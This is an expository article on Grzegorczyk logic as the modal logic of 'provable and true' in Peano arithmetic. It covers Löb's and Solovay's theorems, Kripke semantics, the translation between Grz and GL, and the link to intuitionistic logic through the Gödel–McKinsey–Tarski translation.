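# Grzegorczyk logic: the modal logic of "provable and true"

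## What can arithmetic prove about its own proofs?

Grzegorczyk logic (Grz), named after the Polish logician Andrzej Grzegorczyk, is a modal logic that extends ordinary propositional logic with an operator □, called the box. Philosophers often read the box as "necessarily", but in Grz it also has an exact mathematical reading, "provable in arithmetic, and true". This reading makes Grz part of provability logic, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what formal theories of arithmetic can prove about their own proofs.

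The usual example of such a theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), a first-order theory of the natural numbers with axioms for addition and multiplication and an induction schema. PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so every sentence that PA proves is true. "Provable in PA" and "provable in PA, and true" therefore apply to the same sentences. But PA cannot prove that the two notions coincide, and it proves different general laws about each.

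Provability logicians write □A for "A is provable" and ⊡A, with the strong box, for A ∧ □A, "A is true and provable". The box of Grz therefore corresponds to the strong box. □A and ⊡A are equivalent exactly when □A implies A, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 determines when PA can prove this implication.

### Löb's theorem

PA is a theory of numbers, so a statement about proofs has to enter it in coded form. Each formula and each proof receives a number, its Gödel number. There is then an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) which holds when p codes a correct proof from PA's axioms of the formula with code x. Prov(A) is the sentence that some such p exists for the code of A. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, Löb isolated three properties of this predicate, which simplified a more complicated list that Hilbert and Bernays had drawn up in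 1939:

1. If PA proves A, then PA proves Prov(A).
2. PA proves Prov(A → B) → (Prov(A) → Prov(B)).
3. PA proves Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)).

The list lacks the reflection schema, Prov(A) → A ("if A is provable, then A"). Every instance of reflection is true, because PA proves only truths. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves Prov(A) → A only if it already proves A.

Löb was answering a question Leon Henkin had posed in 1952. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked about a sentence H equivalent to its own provability, so that PA proves H ↔ Prov(H). It is not obvious from the construction whether H is provable, or even true. But PA proves Prov(H) → H, so by Löb's theorem PA proves H.

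The proof needs the three conditions and Gödel's diagonal lemma, which supplies, for any arithmetical property, a sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own code's having that property. Suppose that PA proves Prov(A) → A. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B for which PA proves B ↔ (Prov(B) → A). Then:

1. PA proves Prov(B) → Prov(Prov(B) → A), by the first two conditions applied to the equivalence.
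2. PA proves Prov(B) → (Prov(Prov(B)) → Prov(A)), by the second condition.
3. PA proves Prov(B) → Prov(Prov(B)), by the third condition.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give Prov(B) → Prov(A).
5. The supposition turns this into Prov(B) → A.
6. Step 5 is the right-hand side of the equivalence for B, so PA proves B. By the first condition PA proves Prov(B), and by step 5 it proves A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is a contradiction, ⊥. The sentence Prov(⊥) → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬Prov(⊥), the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proved this statement, it would also prove ⊥, so a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency.

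When PA proves A, it trivially proves the reflection instance Prov(A) → A. When PA does not prove A, Prov(A) is false, so the instance is vacuously true, but by Löb's theorem PA cannot prove it.

Gödel's sentence G illustrates the difference between "provable" and "provable and true". PA proves G ↔ ¬Prov(G). It does not prove G, because it would then prove both Prov(G) and ¬Prov(G). So Prov(G) and G ∧ Prov(G) are both false. PA refutes G ∧ Prov(G), since G is equivalent to ¬Prov(G). But it does not refute Prov(G), because ¬Prov(G) is equivalent to G, which PA does not prove.

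### GL, S4 and the reflection axiom

Modal logic can express such facts as general laws. Its formulas are built from propositional atoms p, q and so on, the usual connectives, and the box □. A realization f assigns a sentence of arithmetic to each atom, keeps the connectives, and replaces □ with Prov, so □p becomes Prov(f(p)). A formula expresses a law that PA can prove about provability if PA proves all its realizations.

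The basic modal logic K has as axioms all propositional tautologies and □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Its rules are modus ponens and necessitation, which passes from a theorem A to □A. Löb's first two conditions match the rule of necessitation and the K axiom. Two extensions of K matter here:

- S4 adds □A → A and □A → □□A.
- GL, for Gödel and Löb, adds the single schema □(□A → A) → □A.

The GL schema is the formalized version of Löb's theorem, which states that PA proves Prov(Prov(A) → A) → Prov(A). Löb also proved this version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the schema first appeared as a modal principle in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not consider arithmetic.

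GL needs no separate axiom □A → □□A because it can derive the formula using the strong box, A ∧ □A. In K one can prove A → (□(A ∧ □A) → (A ∧ □A)), since □(A ∧ □A) implies □A. By necessitation and the K axiom, □A then implies □(□(A ∧ □A) → (A ∧ □A)). This is the antecedent of the GL schema with A ∧ □A in place of A, so □A implies □(A ∧ □A), and hence □□A.

S4 and GL share □A → □□A but differ on the reflection axiom, □A → A. Gödel used S4 in 1933 to interpret intuitionistic logic and mentioned that provability might serve as its modal operator. For provability in a fixed formal theory, however, reflection cannot be a law. If it were, □⊥ → ⊥ would be a theorem, and necessitation would give □(□⊥ → ⊥). In arithmetical terms, PA would prove its own consistency and also prove that it had done so. By the GL schema, □(□⊥ → ⊥) yields □⊥, which together with □⊥ → ⊥ yields ⊥. So no consistent logic with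 the rule of necessitation contains both the reflection axiom and the GL schema.

The same axiom holds for the strong box, because ⊡A → A is the tautology (A ∧ □A) → A. PA therefore proves every realization of it without relying on its own soundness. In GL, the strong box also satisfies the other principles of S4, plus Grzegorczyk's axiom.

### Kripke models

Showing that a logic does not prove a formula requires a countermodel. A Kripke model consists of a set of points, an accessibility relation between them, and a truth value for each atom at each point. The connectives work as usual at each point, and □A holds at a point if A holds at every point accessible from it. Requirements on the relation correspond to axioms. The axiom □A → A is valid when every point is accessible from itself, and □A → □□A is valid when the relation is transitive.

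The GL schema is valid exactly when the relation is transitive and has no infinite ascending chain, meaning an endless path of accessibility steps. Suppose that □A fails at a point w. Then A fails at some point accessible from w. Since there are no infinite chains, we can choose such a point v from which no further failure of A is accessible. At v, □A holds and A fails, so □A → A fails, and hence □(□A → A) fails at w. No point can be accessible from itself, since repeating that step would give an infinite chain. In a finite transitive model, the chain condition is equivalent to irreflexivity.

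The smallest countermodel to □A → A is a single point from which nothing is accessible. At that point □⊥ holds vacuously, but ⊥ fails. Such end points have a counterpart in arithmetic. Since PA cannot prove its own consistency, adding the false axiom Prov(⊥) to PA gives a consistent theory.

Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL is complete for these models, meaning that any formula that holds at every point of every finite, transitive, irreflexive model is a theorem of GL. This remains true if the models are restricted to trees. Segerberg did not know that the logic had anything to do with arithmetic. De Jongh and Kripke proved the completeness of GL independently. The theorem makes GL decidable, because a search through trees of bounded depth either finds a countermodel or shows that there is none.

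GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p. If a model's root has access to exactly two end points, and p is true at one and false at the other, then neither □p nor □¬p is true at the root.

### Solovay's two theorems

By the early 1970s it was clear that PA proves every realization of every theorem of GL, which follows directly from the three conditions and the formalized Löb theorem. It was harder to tell whether GL was missing some law. Robert Solovay answered that question in 1976 with two theorems.

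**First theorem.** GL proves A if and only if PA proves every realization of A.

**Second theorem.** S proves A if and only if every realization of A is true.

The axioms of the logic S are all theorems of GL and all instances of the reflection schema □A → A, and its only rule is modus ponens. S cannot include necessitation. It has ¬□⊥ as a theorem, which is true because PA is consistent, and necessitation would then give □¬□⊥, the false claim that PA proves its own consistency. So although reflection is true of provability in PA, PA cannot prove every instance of it.

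*Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* (Icard and Joosten, 2012) outlines the first proof. If GL does not prove A, then by Segerberg's theorem there is a finite tree with A false at its root. We number its points from 1 to n, with 1 as the root, and add a new root 0 from which all of them are accessible. We then define a function h from the natural numbers to the points of this extended tree, starting at 0. If x codes a PA-proof that the limit of h is not y, for some y accessible from h's current point, then h moves to y at step x. Otherwise it stays where it is. The definition is circular because it mentions proofs about h itself, but the diagonal lemma justifies it.

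Let λᵢ be the sentence "the limit of h is i". Because h moves only along the accessibility relation, and the tree is finite and has no loops, h must come to rest. PA proves that exactly one λᵢ holds. It also proves two facts that copy the structure of the tree into arithmetic:

- If j is accessible from i, then λᵢ implies ¬Prov(¬λⱼ). Otherwise a proof of ¬λⱼ would turn up while h was at i, and h would move.
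- If i is not 0, then λᵢ implies that PA proves that the limit is one of the points accessible from i. For h reached i only on a proof that it would not stay there, and PA can also verify that h did reach i.

Solovay's realization f sends each atom p to the disjunction of the λᵢ for the points i where p is true. Induction on the subformulas B of A, using the two facts for the box case, shows that for every point i from 1 to n, PA proves λᵢ → f(B) if B is true at i, and λᵢ → ¬f(B) if B is false at i. Since A is false at point 1, PA proves λ₁ → ¬f(A).

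In reality h never leaves 0. If it came to rest at some other point i, it would have moved there because PA proved ¬λᵢ, which would then be false. So λ₀ is true and, by the first fact, PA does not prove ¬λ₁. But PA would prove ¬λ₁ if it proved f(A), so f(A) is not a theorem of PA, as Solovay needed to show.

In the three-point example with two end points, let 2 be the end point where p holds. The realization sends p to λ₂, and by the theorem, PA does not prove Prov(λ₂) ∨ Prov(¬λ₂). It follows that PA proves neither λ₂ nor its negation, so λ₂ is undecidable in PA.

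The second theorem comes from the same construction. Its proof depends on a reduction stated in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026), by which S proves A exactly when GL proves that A follows from the finitely many reflection instances □B → B where □B is a subformula of A. If GL does not prove this, some finite model has a root at which those instances hold and A fails. The extra point 0 can then copy the truth values of the atoms at that root, and the reflection instances extend the induction to 0. PA therefore proves λ₀ → ¬f(A), and since λ₀ is true, f(A) is false. The reduction also makes S decidable.

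Saitou and Noguchi have checked both of Solovay's theorems in the proof assistant Lean, along with Löb's theorem and the second incompleteness theorem. The correctness of these results is beyond reasonable doubt. Solovay's first theorem had a reputation for having only one proof, and Icard and Joosten report that Giovanni Sambin named it in 2009 when a mailing list of logicians asked for important theorems of that kind. They also complain that the arithmetical content of Solovay's realization is "not exactly transparent". Other proofs have since appeared. *Solovay's completeness without fixed points* (2017) replaces the self-referential construction. In *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search*, Becker and Sierra Miranda (2026) embed a failed search for a GL proof in arithmetic, where Solovay embedded a Kripke model. Their proof keeps Solovay's central idea, since a failed search is also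 a finite tree.

### Which theories obey GL?

PA is much stronger than the first theorem requires. De Jongh and others showed in 1991 that GL is the provability logic of every Σ₁-sound theory that has a suitably simple axiomatization and contains IΔ₀+EXP. IΔ₀+EXP restricts induction to formulas with bounded quantifiers and adds an axiom that 2ˣ exists for every x. A theory is Σ₁-sound if it proves no false sentence of the form "there is an x such that A(x)", where all quantifiers in A are bounded.

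The second condition can be weakened but not dropped. Saitou and Noguchi checked a generalization by Albert Visser for theories with at least induction for Σ₁ formulas. If such a theory proves some n-fold iteration of Prov on ⊥, its provability logic is GL plus the axiom □ⁿ⊥ for the least such n. Otherwise, the logic is GL. For example, PA plus the false axiom Prov(⊥) is consistent and proves its own inconsistency, so its provability logic contains □⊥.

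Because so many theories share GL, it does not distinguish theories with finitely many axioms from theories that need infinitely many, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Changing the underlying logic does change the provability logic. Heyting arithmetic, the intuitionistic counterpart of PA, has provability principles that PA lacks, and according to *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018), Solovay's method does not work for it.

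Less is known about theories weaker than IΔ₀+EXP. The best-known case is IΔ₀+Ω₁, which replaces the exponential axiom with the weaker one that x raised to the power log x always exists. Every theorem of GL is still a law there, but it is not known whether the theory also obeys some law that PA does not. Berarducci and Verbrugge obtained partial results in 1993. One obstacle is the second fact about h, which requires the theory to prove that h has reached i whenever it has. PA can do this because it proves formalized Σ₁-completeness, the principle that every true existential sentence of the simple kind above is provable. Saitou and Noguchi list as an open problem whether S¹₂ proves the same principle. Icard and Joosten treat S¹₂ as equivalent to IΔ₀+Ω₁ in this context. They also point out that if S¹₂ proved a related principle for certain bounded formulas, NP would equal coNP.

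The question still appears to be open in late 2026. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its March 2024 revision, describes it as open, and the new proof by Becker and Sierra Miranda still assumes exponentiation.

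## Why is Grzegorczyk logic the logic of "provable and true"?

Grz consists of S4 plus Grzegorczyk's axiom, □(□(A → □A) → A) → A. Grzegorczyk's paper, on relational systems and topological spaces, appeared in 1967, nine years before Solovay's theorems. The strong box satisfies all the principles of Grz. Less obviously, it satisfies no others, so Grz contains every modal law of "provable and true". The proof compares the Kripke models of Grz with those of GL.

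### Grzegorczyk's axiom

The axiom is easier to read with the diamond, ◇. The formula ◇A abbreviates ¬□¬A, and it holds at a point if A holds at some point accessible from it. Wołoszyn (2025), in *Grzegorczyk Logic Unlocked*, rewrites the axiom as

p ∨ ◇(¬p ∧ □(p → □p)).

In other words, if p is false at a point, then p is false at some accessible point, and p → □p is true from there on. After that point, p may become true, but it cannot then become false again.

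This holds in every finite partial order, meaning a finite model whose accessibility relation is reflexive, transitive and antisymmetric (no two different points are accessible from each other). Suppose p fails at w. Let v be a maximal point among those accessible from w where p fails, so that p holds at every other point accessible from v. Let u be any point accessible from v where p is true. By antisymmetry, v is not accessible from u, so p is true at every point accessible from u. So □(p → □p) holds at v and p fails there, as the axiom requires.

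Without antisymmetry the axiom can fail, for example in a model with two points, each accessible from itself and from the other, where p is true at only one. The relation is reflexive and transitive, so S4 holds. But □p is false at the point where p is true, so p → □p fails there. Both points can access that point, so □(p → □p) fails at both, and the axiom fails at the point where p is false. Grz is therefore strictly stronger than S4.

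Antisymmetry is not enough in infinite models. Suppose each point in an infinite chain w₀, w₁, w₂, … has access to itself and all later points, and p is true exactly at the odd-numbered points. No two distinct points are mutually accessible, but p keeps alternating between true and false along the chain, and the axiom fails at w₀. Wołoszyn uses this example to correct a misunderstanding in the literature about which models Grz describes. For a reflexive and transitive relation, the exact condition is that no endless path has every step leading to a point different from the one before. The proof uses a weak form of the axiom of choice. Two mutually accessible points violate the condition because a path can go back and forth between them forever.

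Grz is nevertheless complete for finite partial orders, meaning that any formula that holds at every point of every finite partial order is a theorem of Grz. Bilotta, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2026), in *Growing HOLMS*, checked a proof of this in the proof assistant HOL Light. If A is not a theorem, the proof builds a countermodel whose points are maximal consistent lists of formulas. These formulas come from a finite set based on the subformulas of A, so the model is finite. It follows, as with GL, that Grz is decidable.

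Bilotta and colleagues also checked that adding Grzegorczyk's axiom to K alone is enough to derive S4. Reflection (□A → A) follows because □A implies □(□(A → □A) → A), from which the axiom gives A.

### A last change of truth value

Wołoszyn also proposes a replacement for the axiom. He calls p contingent at a point if ◇p and ◇¬p both hold there. He calls p penultimate if p is true, can become false, and would then stay false:

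penultimate(p) = p ∧ ◇¬p ∧ □(¬p → □¬p).

One of his illustrations is a light bulb that still glows but could burn out at any moment, and would then never shine again. His axiom is

contingent(p) → ◇(penultimate(p) ∨ penultimate(¬p)).

So whatever is contingent can reach a state where its truth value can change only once more. In a finite partial order, any point v that is maximal among those where p is contingent is such a state. Suppose p is true at v. At any point accessible from v where p is false, p is no longer contingent, so it stays false. Hence p is penultimate at v. If p is false at v, the same argument applies to ¬p.

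Over S4 the new axiom is equivalent to Grzegorczyk's. To derive Grzegorczyk's axiom from the new one, suppose that p is false. If p can never become true, p → □p holds everywhere from here on. Otherwise p is contingent, so p or ¬p is penultimate at some accessible point. If ¬p is penultimate there, that is the point Grzegorczyk's axiom requires. If p is penultimate there, a later point has p false for good, and p → □p holds vacuously from then on.

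The equivalence needs S4. In a model where each point has access to at most one point, nothing is contingent, so Wołoszyn's axiom holds trivially, even though the relation need not be reflexive or transitive. Wołoszyn leaves open which models his axiom describes when S4 is not assumed.

### From Grz to GL and back

The models of Grz resemble those of GL. GL is complete for finite, transitive, irreflexive models, and Grz for finite partial orders, which have a loop at every point. The splitting translation A⁺ makes up for the missing loops. It leaves atoms and connectives alone and replaces every box with a strong box:

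- p⁺ = p and ⊥⁺ = ⊥
- (A → B)⁺ = A⁺ → B⁺, and likewise for the other connectives
- (□A)⁺ = A⁺ ∧ □A⁺

**Theorem.** Grz proves A if and only if GL proves A⁺.

Let M be a finite GL model, and let M° be the same model with a loop added at every point. Then A⁺ holds at a point of M exactly when A holds at that point of M°. The proof is by induction on A, and only the box case is not immediate. (□B)⁺ holds at w in M exactly when B⁺ holds at w and at every point accessible from w. By the induction hypothesis, this is equivalent to B holding in M° at w and at all those points. Because of the added loop, these are exactly the points accessible from w in M°, so the condition is equivalent to □B holding at w in M°.

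M° is a finite partial order. If two different points were accessible from each other, then by transitivity each would be accessible from itself in M, which is irreflexive.

Conversely, deleting the loops from a finite partial order gives a finite GL model. The relation remains transitive because antisymmetry prevents two steps between different points from returning to the start. Adding the loops back restores the original partial order. So A has a countermodel among the finite partial orders exactly when A⁺ has one among the finite GL models. The theorem then follows from the completeness of the two logics.

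Bilotta and colleagues call this the Kuznetsov–Goldblatt–Boolos theorem. Alexander Kuznetsov and Alexei Muravitsky, Robert Goldblatt, and George Boolos all studied this strong form of provability. Saitou and Noguchi credit Goldblatt and Boolos (1980, *Provability in arithmetic and a schema of Grzegorczyk*) with applying the theorem to arithmetic.

### Arithmetical completeness

Under the strong reading, a realization f turns □A into f(A) ∧ Prov(f(A)) instead of Prov(f(A)). Translating A into A⁺ and then applying the ordinary realization gives the same sentence. By Solovay's first theorem, GL proves A⁺ exactly when PA proves all these sentences. Hence:

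**Theorem.** Grz proves A if and only if PA proves every realization of A under the strong reading.

The role of Löb's theorem becomes clearer in a direct proof that the strong box satisfies Grzegorczyk's axiom. Under the strong reading, ◇A means "A is true or consistent with PA", since the negation of ¬A ∧ Prov(¬A) is A ∨ ¬Prov(¬A). Let C be the sentence "A is false, and the implication from A to A ∧ Prov(A) is provable and true". The axiom requires that if A is false, then C is true or consistent with PA. PA can prove this by distinguishing two cases:

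- Suppose that A is false but provable. PA cannot rule this out. The implication in C is true because A is false, and it is provable because both A and Prov(A) are provable. So C is true.
- Suppose that A is false and unprovable. By the formalized Löb theorem, Prov(A) → A is also unprovable, so "A is false but provable" is consistent with PA. By the reasoning of the previous case, that sentence implies C, so C is consistent with PA too.

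PA's consistency is a penultimate truth in Wołoszyn's sense. The sentence ¬Prov(⊥) is true, and its negation is consistent with PA. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove its own inconsistency, and PA proves this conditional by Löb's third condition.

According to Saitou and Noguchi, the completeness theorem holds for every theory covered by Visser's generalization whose provability logic is GL. The theorem fails for PA plus the false axiom Prov(⊥). This theory proves that every sentence is provable in it, so it also proves that "provable and true" is equivalent to "true". The law p → □p therefore holds for this theory under the strong reading, but Grz does not prove that law.

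### Always provable and always true

For the ordinary box, Solovay needed two logics, since S contains □p → p and GL does not. For the strong box, one logic is enough:

**Theorem.** PA proves every realization of A⁺ if and only if every realization of A⁺ is true.

PA proves only truths, so only one direction needs an argument. If PA does not prove every realization of A⁺, then GL does not prove A⁺, so A⁺ fails at the root r of some finite GL model. We add a new point s below r, with access to r and to everything accessible from r, and give the atoms the same truth values at s as at r.

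For every subformula B of A, B⁺ then has the same truth value at s as at r. This is immediate for atoms, and the connectives preserve it. For a box, (□B)⁺ holds at s exactly when B⁺ holds at s, at r and at every point accessible from r. By the induction hypothesis, B⁺ holds at s if it holds at r, so this is equivalent to (□B)⁺ holding at r. In particular, A⁺ fails at s.

The reflection instances needed for S also hold at s. Every boxed subformula of A⁺ has the form □B⁺, where □B is a subformula of A. If □B⁺ holds at s, then B⁺ holds at r, which is accessible from s, so B⁺ also holds at s. Thus all the relevant instances of □C → C hold at s, while A⁺ fails there. By the reduction of S to GL, S does not prove A⁺, and by Solovay's second theorem some realization of A⁺ is false.

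The copying step fails for the ordinary box. A copy placed below the one-point countermodel to □p → p has access to a point where p is false, so □p is false at the copy, which makes □p → p true there.

Esakia (2009), in *Around provability logic*, states the theorem for sentences that are provable and true, which he calls "demonstrable", and credits the main result to Boolos's book on provability logic. Esakia also places the ordinary and strong boxes in a larger family of predicates, which has a member (E → A) ∧ Prov(A), "A is provable, and true if E is true", for each fixed sentence E. This predicate is ordinary provability when E is a contradiction and "provable and true" when E is a tautology. Every member of the family satisfies □A → □□A and a version of Grzegorczyk's axiom that ends in □A instead of A.

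Löb's theorem fails for some members of the family. Let E be the statement that PA is consistent, and let A be Prov(⊥), the statement that PA is inconsistent. Suppose A is provable, and true if PA is consistent. Then PA is inconsistent, because if it were consistent, A would be true and PA would be inconsistent after all. PA can prove this implication, which is reflection for A under the modified predicate, but it does not prove A. The second incompleteness theorem still holds for this predicate, because the condition added for the consistency statement is the trivial "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent".

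### A formula that Grz does not prove

A model with three points refutes the formula ◇□a → □◇a, which would mean that if a can become permanently true, then a always remains possible. Every point has access to itself, and the root also has access to two end points, with a true at the first and false at the second. □a holds at the first end point, so ◇□a holds at the root, but ◇a fails at the second, so □◇a fails at the root. Removing each point's access to itself gives a GL countermodel to the translated formula.

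Since Grz does not prove the formula, some realization of it must be false under the strong reading. We can find one without Solovay's construction. The theory PA plus Prov(⊥) is consistent, so by Rosser's version of the first incompleteness theorem it leaves some sentence a undecided.

- Because a is consistent with PA plus Prov(⊥), and Prov(⊥) implies Prov(a), the sentence a ∧ Prov(a) is consistent with PA. So ◇□a is true.
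- For the same reason, ¬a ∧ Prov(¬a) is consistent with PA. PA therefore does not prove that a is "true or consistent with PA", so □◇a is false.

The two end points of the model correspond to the two ways of deciding a in PA plus Prov(⊥).

### Computer-checked proofs

The splitting translation also gives a practical way to decide whether Grz proves a formula. Bilotta and colleagues built a prover in HOL Light that translates a formula A into A⁺ and passes it to their existing prover for GL. If the search succeeds, HOL Light certifies that A is a theorem of Grz. If the search fails, the program extracts a GL countermodel, adds the loops, and checks that A fails in the resulting model.

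The prover took 1.58 seconds on a mid-range personal computer to prove Wołoszyn's axiom. For ◇□a → □◇a, it returned the three-point countermodel. The translation gave Wołoszyn's axiom a size of 4,359 in the normal form used for the search, compared with 59 for the other formula.

This is because A⁺ contains two copies of everything under a box, so each nested box roughly doubles the length of the formula. The growth comes from the translation, not from Grz itself. Deciding theoremhood is PSPACE-complete for both logics, so it needs only memory polynomial in the length of the formula. Bilotta and colleagues suggest either adapting a standard technique that replaces repeated subformulas with new atoms, or searching for proofs directly in Grz with the rules from Dyckhoff and Negri's *Cut-free sequent system for Grzegorczyk logic* (2013).

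The HOL Light work covers the modal half of the argument, from Grz to GL. Saitou and Noguchi have checked both halves in Lean. They prove the equivalence between Grz and GL, the corresponding equivalence between Grz and S, and the arithmetical completeness of Grz for both "always provable" and "always true".

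## How does intuitionistic logic acquire a reading in terms of provability?

Intuitionistic logic is the logic of constructive mathematics. Intuitionists hold that a mathematical statement is true only if it has a proof. They reject excluded middle, p ∨ ¬p, as a general law because we may have neither a proof of p nor a proof that p is impossible. They also reject the step from ¬¬p to p.

The usual informal account of the connectives, named after Brouwer, Heyting and Kolmogorov, explains them in terms of proofs. A proof of A ∧ B consists of a proof of each part. A proof of A ∨ B consists of a proof of one part and an indication of which part it proves. A proof of A → B is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and ¬A means A → ⊥. This account leaves "proof" and "method" undefined. Grz offers a precise classical substitute through a translation that is older than Grz.

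### The translation

The Gödel–McKinsey–Tarski translation T turns intuitionistic formulas into modal ones:

- T(p) = □p and T(⊥) = ⊥
- T(A ∧ B) = T(A) ∧ T(B)
- T(A ∨ B) = T(A) ∨ T(B)
- T(A → B) = □(T(A) → T(B))

It follows that T(¬A) is □¬T(A). S4 proves T(A) → □T(A) for every A. When T(A) begins with a box, this is an instance of the axiom □A → □□A, and for conjunctions and disjunctions, it follows from the same result for their parts. So if the box means "provable and true", every translated sentence that is true is also provable.

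*Modal Translation of Substructural Logics* (Hartonas, 2018) recounts that Gödel presented the idea at Karl Menger's colloquium in Vienna in 1932 and published it the following year. He stated that S4 proves the translation of every intuitionistic theorem, and conjectured the converse. His version placed the boxes slightly differently, and Dyckhoff and Negri note that the conjecture fails if one reads him literally. Intuitionistic logic does not prove (p → p) → (p ∨ ¬p), which would give excluded middle, but S4 proves the literal translation, □(p → p) → □(p ∨ ¬p), because p ∨ ¬p is a classical tautology. Gödel presumably meant the translation to apply to the parts of a formula as well.

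McKinsey and Tarski proved the conjecture in 1948, using algebraic models of both logics. Grzegorczyk then showed that the translation also works for his stronger logic. His original axiom was longer than the one used today, which is due to Segerberg. The translation does not work for every logic stronger than S4, because some prove translations of formulas that intuitionistic logic rejects. S5, for example, which adds ¬□A → □¬□A to S4, proves □p ∨ □¬□p, the translation of excluded middle.

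### Why the translation works for Grz

A Kripke model for intuitionistic logic is a partial order in which atoms are persistent, meaning that an atom true at a point stays true at all accessible points. One can think of the points as states of knowledge. Conjunction and disjunction work as usual, but A → B holds at a point w only if B holds at every point accessible from w where A holds. So ¬A holds at w only if A fails at every accessible point. Intuitionistic logic is complete for finite models of this kind.

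**Theorem.** Intuitionistic logic proves A if and only if Grz proves T(A).

Suppose intuitionistic logic does not prove A. Then A fails at some point of a finite intuitionistic model. This model is a finite partial order, so it is also a model of Grz. By induction, every formula B holds at the same points as T(B). For an atom p, □p holds at w when p holds at every point accessible from w, which by persistence is equivalent to p holding at w. For an implication, the box in T expresses the intuitionistic condition on accessible points. So T(A) fails at the same point as A, and Grz does not prove T(A).

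Conversely, suppose that Grz does not prove T(A). Then T(A) fails in a model on some finite partial order, but the atoms in this model need not be persistent. We define a new model on the same points by making each atom p true exactly where □p was true. The new atoms are persistent because the order is transitive. The same induction shows that each formula B holds in the new model exactly where T(B) held in the old one, so A fails in an intuitionistic model.

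The formula p → (q → p) shows why the translation must put a box on atoms. It is an intuitionistic theorem, but without those boxes its translation would be □(p → □(q → p)), which fails at the root if p is true there and a later point has q true and p false.

The same proof works for S4 after one additional step. Models of S4 can contain different points that are accessible from each other, so we first merge them. The resulting partial order is the skeleton of the model. Merging doesn't change the truth of translated formulas, because one that is true at any of the merged points is true at all of them.

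Dyckhoff and Negri show how to turn a Grz proof of T(A) into an intuitionistic proof of A, which arguments by countermodel do not. In their proof system for Grz, one may prove □B by proving B at an arbitrary accessible point, with □(B → □B) as an extra assumption. The difficulty is to show that this assumption does not make T(A) provable when A is not intuitionistically provable. When B is the translated implication T(C) → T(D), the extra assumption becomes the assumption C in the intuitionistic proof. A proof of C → D may assume C anyway, so nothing new becomes provable.

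### Modal companions

A modal companion of a logic L is a modal logic above S4 that proves T(A) exactly when L proves A. Intuitionistic logic has many companions, of which S4 is the smallest. Esakia proved in 1979 that Grz is the largest. So if a reading of the box yields a companion of intuitionistic logic, every law it obeys also holds for "provable and true".

Bezhanishvili and Carai (2025) outline the proof in *Esakia's theorem for the amended monadic intuitionistic calculus*. Let M be any companion of intuitionistic logic. Since Grz is complete for finite partial orders, it is enough to show that every theorem of M holds in each finite partial order F, whatever the truth values of the atoms. Because M is a companion, it has a structure G whose skeleton is F. In general, G is infinite and has a topology. Merging the mutually accessible points of G turns it into F and preserves the validity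 of modal formulas. The theorems of M are valid in G, so they are also valid in F.

The Blok–Esakia theorem, which Wim Blok and Leo Esakia proved independently in 1976, extends this connection to all superintuitionistic logics, the logics that contain intuitionistic logic. It pairs each such logic L with Grz plus the translations of all theorems of L. This pairing is a one-to-one correspondence between the superintuitionistic logics and the normal extensions of Grz (those closed under necessitation and substitution), and it preserves inclusion in both directions. A normal extension of Grz is therefore determined by the intuitionistic formulas whose translations it proves. This does not hold for normal extensions of S4 in general, because S4 and Grz are different logics that prove the same translations.

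Two examples show how the correspondence works:

- Classical logic has S5 as its smallest companion. Its largest is Grz plus p → □p, where the box has no effect because □p is equivalent to p.
- Adding the weak excluded middle, ¬p ∨ ¬¬p, to intuitionistic logic corresponds to adding ◇□p → □◇p to Grz. This is the formula that the three-point model refuted earlier.

It is not known how far the theorem extends to weaker logics. *Fundamental Logic Through the Lens of Modality* (2026) leaves open whether fundamental logic, which is weaker than intuitionistic logic, has a greatest companion of the appropriate kind.

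### Excluded middle in arithmetic

Combining T with the splitting translation and Solovay's first theorem connects intuitionistic logic to arithmetic. The following are equivalent:

1. Intuitionistic logic proves A.
2. Grz proves T(A).
3. GL proves T(A)⁺.
4. PA proves every realization of T(A)⁺.

In the combined translation, an atom p becomes "p is true and provable", and an implication becomes "the implication holds, and PA proves that it does". With the strong box, a formula's realizations are all true exactly when PA proves them all. Every formula that intuitionistic logic does not prove therefore has a false realization, not just an unprovable one.

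Excluded middle has a simple one. Its translation is □p ∨ □¬□p. Let p be Prov(⊥), the statement that PA is inconsistent.

- The left side becomes Prov(⊥) ∧ Prov(Prov(⊥)), which is equivalent to Prov(⊥) by Löb's third condition.
- The formula ¬□p is therefore equivalent to ¬Prov(⊥), and the right side says that PA is consistent and proves its own consistency. PA refutes this, by the formalized second incompleteness theorem.

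So the whole disjunction is equivalent in PA to "PA is inconsistent". This is false, and PA neither proves nor refutes it.

With the same p, the translation of ¬¬p → p is also equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". But PA proves the translation of the intuitionistic theorem ¬¬(p ∨ ¬p). Under the strong reading of □, PA proves ¬□¬Prov(⊥), and it also proves that this sentence is provable.

The result depends on the theory. Adding the false axiom Prov(⊥) to PA makes "provable and true" equivalent to "true", so the same translation yields classical logic.

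### Is this what intuitionists mean?

An intuitionist can accept all these theorems and still deny that they explain the constructive meaning of the connectives. "True" in "provable and true" means classically true, and Prov(A) means only that some proof exists, without giving one. The informal account of A → B requires a method for converting proofs of A into proofs of B, while the translation requires only that PA prove a classical implication.

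The translation of ¬p concerns only proofs in PA, whereas intuitionists do not tie proof to a single formal system. Gödel's sentence G, which PA proves equivalent to its own unprovability, illustrates the difference. PA refutes G ∧ Prov(G), so if p is realized as G, PA proves the translation of ¬p. But G is true, and an intuitionist who trusts PA has an informal argument for it and so cannot accept ¬G.

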